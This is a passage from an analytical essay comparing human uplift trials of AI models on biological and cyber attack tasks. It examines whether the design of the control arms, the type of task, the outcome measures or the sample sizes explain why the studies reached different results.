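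The interviewees also wanted clearer reporting of controls. Paskov and colleagues note that published studies often leave out methods for safety reasons, and cite Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 as an example. Safety is a good reason to withhold dangerous tasks and answers, but not to withhold a list of blocked websites, a description of the supervision or the number of control participants who admitted using AI.

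## How much of the disagreement the control conditions explain

Most control arms allowed internet access but not AI, yet the results range from no detectable uplift to odds of success more than four times as high with AI. The table compares the studies. "Undisclosed" marks details the organisation has not published.

| Study | Control arm could use | Control arm could not use | Model arm also had | Models | Participants | Outcome | Result |
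|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND planning, 2024 | English-language internet | Print, dark web; rule on chatbots undisclosed | One of two chatbots, safeguards on | Summer 2023, names undisclosed | 12 teams of three | Expert score for an attack plan | −0.22 on a 9-point scale, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Search engines, databases, articles | Generative AI | GPT-4, safeguards off for experts only | 2023 | 50 biology experts, 50 students | Graded answers to five questions | +0.88 (experts) and +0.25 (students) out of 10, not significant after correction |
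| Meta planning, 2024 | Internet | Undisclosed | Llama 3 with search, code and a paper collection; safeguards undisclosed | 2024 | Teams of two, number undisclosed | Expert score for an attack plan | Not significant, size undisclosed |
| Anthropic planning, 2025 | "Basic internet resources" | Details undisclosed | Claude Opus 4, safeguards off | 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Rubric score for an attack plan | 63% against 25%, a ratio of 2.5 |
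| Los Alamos, 2025 | Any non-AI material online, some expert help | AI | o1 | Late 2024 | 10 novices | Three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 at first attempt, inconclusive |
| AISI protocols, 2025 | "The internet alone" | Undisclosed | AI, names undisclosed | Undisclosed | Non-experts, number undisclosed | Feasible written protocol | Odds ratio of 4.7 |
| Active Site, 2026 | Free online sources, including video | AI, posting on forums, messaging | Several leading models, safety classifiers off | Mid-2025 | 153 novices | Three laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%, not significant |
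| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Web search and other sources | AI, including search summaries | Several leading models, safeguards on | Mid-2025 | 10 novices, 47 people with science backgrounds | Biology problems on screen | Odds ratio of 4.16, a ratio of about 3.5 |
| Meta cyber, 2024 | Search engine and hacking tools | Language models | Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 62 employees | Phases of an attack | Novices completed 22% more, not significant |
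| RAND cyber, 2026 | Undisclosed | AI | Several leading models, safeguards on | 2025 | 157 people | Completed attacks | Generally not significant |

### The pattern at the end of 2024

The control condition seemed to explain much of the disagreement among the four studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed in December 2024. The MIT and SecureBio classroom exercise had no internet-only arm and reported potential uplift. The RAND and OpenAI studies both had one and found no significant uplift. Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 reported "minor uplift" but did not make clear whether this was statistically significant. A reader could reasonably have concluded that uplift mostly disappears once researchers add an internet-only arm.

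Later studies by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Scale AI with SecureBio also used internet-only controls, but all reported large uplift. An internet-only control therefore does not guarantee a null result. It remains unclear whether differences between these controls explain why some studies found uplift and others did not.

### RAND and OpenAI

RAND and OpenAI used similar controls to test 2023 models, and neither found significant uplift. This agreement fits the idea that control conditions drive results, but it would also have occurred if those models weren't very helpful.

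The main difference between the two control groups is that only OpenAI reported a ban on chatbots. If RAND's control teams used ChatGPT, the study would have underestimated uplift. OpenAI's student results allow a rough check because the students used GPT-4 with its safeguards in place, as RAND's teams did with their models. GPT-4 raised the students' accuracy by 0.25 points, while RAND's teams with model access scored 0.22 points lower than its control teams. The scales differ slightly, but the two effects are only about half a point apart, and RAND could not reliably detect differences below about 1 point. The results are therefore compatible even if none of RAND's control teams used a chatbot.

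The experts in OpenAI's study gained more, 0.88 points, but they had a version of GPT-4 without safeguards. Fewer refusals could explain the larger gain at least as well as a stricter ban on chatbots could.

### Anthropic and the earlier planning studies

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 is strong evidence against the idea that differences in control conditions explain the disagreement. Its control group had internet access, as in the RAND and OpenAI studies, but scored only 25%, while participants with Opus 4 scored 63%. Control access could account for the whole gap only if participants with better access would have scored 63% without AI.

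RAND's results make it seem unlikely that fuller internet access would have removed most of the uplift Anthropic measured. Even with seven weeks, RAND's internet-only teams averaged 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 9, which is 32% of the way from the bottom to the top. Deloitte marked the plans in Anthropic's study with a different rubric, so the two studies' percentages are only loosely comparable. If fuller access had added 10 points to Anthropic's control score, the uplift ratio would have dropped from 2.5 to 1.8 and the absolute gain from 38 points to 28, which is still substantial.

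Several other things changed between the 2024 studies and Anthropic's trial. The models were newer and no longer refused to help, the participants had two days, and the rubric was new. The evaluators were connected, though. Gryphon Scientific worked on both the RAND and OpenAI studies, and Peppin and colleagues note that Deloitte acquired it in April 2024.

Nobody has tested these changes one at a time, but a few comparisons come close to changing a single feature.

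| What changed | What stayed roughly the same | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4 | Task, rubric and apparently the control group | 1.70 to 2.53 |
| Rubric: old to new, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model and task | About 2.1 to 1.53 |
| Task: Virology Capabilities Test to Long-Form Virology | Rules on AI and range of models | 5.4 to 0.9 |
| Baseline: internet to Claude Opus 4.5, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Task and model under test | About 2 to no significant difference |

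Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 together, yet the uplift ratio was almost 50% higher with Opus 4. A gap of nearly two years between models could easily matter more, so better models are the most likely main reason for the difference between Anthropic's result and the earlier ones. The new rubric also changed the ratio considerably, although Anthropic does not say whether it rescored the same control plans. The lack of refusals probably contributed too, but no published trial has tested this by randomly assigning comparable people to the same model with and without safeguards.

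### Active Site and Scale AI

The models' age cannot explain why Active Site found no significant uplift while Scale AI and SecureBio found a lot. Both studies compared novices who had several leading models from mid-2025 with novices who had the internet but no AI.

The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Zhang and colleagues reported an odds ratio that corresponds to an uplift ratio of about 3.5, with an interval of 2.4 to 5.3. The second estimate is 2.5 times the first, with a rough 95% range of 1.2 to 5.2 when the uncertainty in both is combined. The uplift was therefore probably larger on screen than in the laboratory, but the difference could be modest.

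The control scores don't explain the difference either. Active Site's control arm completed the core sequence 6.6% of the time, and the control arm in the on-screen study answered about 5% of questions correctly. In both studies, the treatment arm could have scored 15 or more times as high as the control arm.

Active Site measured less uplift than Zhang and colleagues, although most known differences in the rules should have produced the opposite result. Active Site banned control participants from asking anyone for help, while Zhang and colleagues report no such rule for their novices. Active Site also blocked AI tools more thoroughly. Both restrictions on the control arm should have made AI look more useful. Active Site's models also had their safety classifiers switched off, while those in the on-screen study kept their normal safeguards.

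Leakage could explain the gap only if about 45 of Active Site's 76 control participants had received the full benefit of AI, which would have reduced a true ratio of 3.5 to 1.42. Only four reported using AI, and they used it only occasionally.

The participants may have mattered more. Half of Active Site's participants came from the biological sciences, whereas the ten people who answered most of the on-screen questions came mainly from fields such as English, psychology and film. People who know some biology may search better without AI, which would reduce uplift. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that previous biology experience changed AI's effect on cell culture (p = 0.27), but they could test this on only one task, and a trial of this size could easily miss such a difference.

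### Is it the difference between thinking and doing?

The kind of task is the most likely explanation for the gap between the two studies. Within the on-screen study, the uplift ratio ranged from 0.9 to 5.4 depending on the problem, even though the rules on AI stayed the same. That range is wider than the difference between the two studies' overall estimates.

*From Protocol to Pipette* attributes the contrast to physical skill and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Romero-Severson and colleagues likewise expected many failures to occur where AI, people and equipment interact.

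Active Site's results only partly support this explanation. Cell culture showed the largest absolute gain from AI, but if manual skill were the main obstacle, it should have shown the smallest, because it depends heavily on sterile technique and judging cells by eye. AI users did worse than the control arm only in cloning, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right DNA fragments and materials. That task is largely intellectual, and the models often got it wrong.

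Hong and colleagues offer an explanation that fits these results better. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert can judge whether a model's answer makes sense. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, what information to include or when an answer is wrong. The ready-made questions in the on-screen study removed much of that difficulty.

How researchers measured success also contributed to the disagreement. To succeed at cloning, Active Site's participants had to produce two pieces of DNA that matched their targets almost exactly. A participant who completed every step but the last counted as a failure. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far participants progressed, they estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped them get further. A study with partial progress as its main outcome might have reported modest uplift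 from the same eight weeks of work.

AI also partly replaced ordinary searching in Active Site's study, where model users made fewer web searches than control participants even though both groups had the same websites. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, that people with AI may overuse it and neglect the internet. Model users may therefore get less from the shared tools than control participants do, which could reduce the measured uplift or even make it negative.

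### What the control arm can still change

The same tools can make a control arm strong on one task and weak on another. For example, both Active Site and Scale AI let control participants watch videos. A video can show a novice how to handle cells, but it is unlikely to answer a virology question that SecureBio kept because non-experts could not solve it with a web search. The two control arms had similar access, but Active Site's probably got more useful help from it.

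The best version of the argument that controls explain the disagreement also takes the task into account, because the value of a search engine depends on what people need to find. To show how demanding a comparison is, researchers therefore need to report how well the control group performed as well as which tools it was allowed to use.

A supplied paper may have had a similar effect in Long-Form Virology, where both arms started with the main source and AI users had no advantage. But Zhang and colleagues disclose that they accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants. The supplied paper could explain why AI added little, but not why the AI users' scores fell slightly over time. This one task is therefore weak evidence for how much a supplied source reduces uplift.

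Differences in control access are more likely to change the size of a large effect than to reverse its direction. In Anthropic's trial, adding 10 points to the control score would still leave the model arm far ahead. Small effects are easier to reverse. In Active Site's trial, five people in the control arm completed the core sequence. If a ban on video had stopped three of them from finishing without changing the model arm's result, the uplift ratio would have risen from 0.79 to about 2.0. That would have reversed the direction of the effect, though the difference would still not have been statistically significant.

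The choice of websites alone probably can't explain an odds ratio as large as AISI's 4.7, but the uplift ratio is uncertain because details about AISI's control arm are missing.

Paskov and colleagues classify the choice of control mainly as a threat to construct validity, which is whether a study measures what it is meant to measure. They classify leakage as a threat to internal validity, which is whether the study correctly identifies the effect of AI.

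### The missing experiment

No published uplift study appears to have compared control groups with different levels of non-AI internet access on the same task. Such a study could directly measure how much access to video, forums or paid journals reduces the benefit of AI. Without one, researchers have to compare studies that also differ in their tasks, participants and scoring.

Anthropic's creative biology trial of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to isolating the effect of the control condition, because it compared the model with both the internet and the already public Opus 4.5 on one task. The uplift was large compared with the internet but not significant compared with Opus 4.5, although the groups were small.

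This result does not explain why the main biological studies disagree, because they used internet-only controls. It does show that allowing AI in the control arm could matter much more than allowing a particular website.

A laboratory version of the missing experiment would be expensive. According to METR (2026), Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. An on-screen version would be easier. Researchers could give one control group ordinary web search, a second the same search plus a folder of key papers, and a third the same search plus a knowledgeable person to ask. All three would attempt the same questions as a group using an AI model.

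The on-screen study's results can be used to estimate the necessary size. For its uplift ratio to fall from 3.5 to Active Site's 1.42, the control arm would have had to answer about 12% of questions correctly instead of 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 245 independent answers per control group, or more if each person answered several questions, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The study would be large, but it would not need a laboratory or eight weeks of attendance.

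### What other researchers blame

Published comparisons rarely treat control access as the main cause of the disagreement. Peppin and colleagues came closest when they compared studies that had an internet baseline with one that did not. They wrote before the large results of 2025 and 2026.

Later writers mostly attribute the disagreement to the task or to the people using AI. The METR article, by a co-author of Active Site's trial, points to participants' skill at using AI and adds that useful tools built on a model may take months to appear. Active Site found no clear link between how much people used AI and their success at cell culture. But the estimate was imprecise, and people can use a model frequently without using it well, so skill remains a plausible part of the explanation.

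Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for having few participants, short sessions and only one model at a time. McCaslin and colleagues also list access to several models as a possible advantage. Having several models might help explain why Scale AI found more uplift than the early planning studies, but not why it found more than Active Site, whose participants also had several models.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* lists leakage into the control arm among the possible causes of a false negative, along with the number and type of participants, the difficulty and length of the task, and how people use the model. If researchers get these slightly wrong, readers may conclude that there is no risk when they should conclude that "this design can't see the risk". The warning applies well to the small laboratory and planning studies. At Active Site, low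 completion rates would explain a missed effect more convincingly than leakage.

SecureBio also suggests a way to investigate the gap between laboratory and on-screen results. Researchers could find where a model misled a novice in the laboratory, then check whether it made the same mistake on a matching benchmark question. If it did, a gap in the model's knowledge would be a likely cause of the failure. If it answered correctly, the novice may have asked the wrong question or left out an important detail.

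*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) places more emphasis on measurement. It argues that policymakers cannot combine findings from studies with different definitions, outcomes and methods of analysis. Even the meaning of "uplift" varies. RAND applies the term to any improvement in human performance from AI, while AISI associates it with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means a change in performance between versions of a model. An average of the ratios in the opening table would therefore have no clear meaning.

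### Which explanations account for most of the difference

Among the studies with 2025 models, differences in the task and the outcome measured probably explain the largest share of the disagreement. People with AI did much better on written plans, protocols and difficult questions, but not clearly better at completing laboratory work. The on-screen study supports this explanation, because its uplift varied greatly from task to task under the same rules on AI use.

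Newer models best explain the change in planning studies between 2024 and 2025, though fewer refusals may also have contributed. Neither factor explains why the Active Site and Scale AI results differ, since the models were similar and the study with more safeguards found more uplift.

Small samples could have caused several studies, especially those by RAND and Los Alamos, to miss a real effect. They explain the large positive results less easily. The 2026 guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, stricter than the usual 0.05. The odds ratios from AISI and Scale AI would both easily meet this threshold if their published intervals are 95% intervals that reflect all the uncertainty. That condition matters for Scale AI because only ten people supplied the answers for six of its eight benchmarks.

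Differences between internet-only controls are a weaker explanation than these for whether a study found uplift, but they could considerably change its size. They matter most when the uplift is small or when researchers report it as a ratio over a low control score. This ranking is tentative because nobody has varied the controls separately. It would change if an experiment showed that a folder of papers or a knowledgeable helper let novices match people with AI.

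### The cyber evidence

The cyber studies provide little evidence about control conditions because there are only two main controlled trials of people attempting attacks, one run by Meta and the other by RAND. Neither found clear uplift, so there is no disagreement between them for the controls to explain.

The larger disagreement is between those human trials and later tests of models working alone. RAND's follow-up with AI agents reused the challenges from an earlier human trial, so newer models and better tools explain the agents' success much better than a change in the control arm could.

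A better control arm also cannot prevent the model from changing during a long cyber trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about a cyber study reported seeing "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after an update. Early and late participants in a trial lasting months, such as RAND's, may therefore use different versions of what seems to be the same tool.
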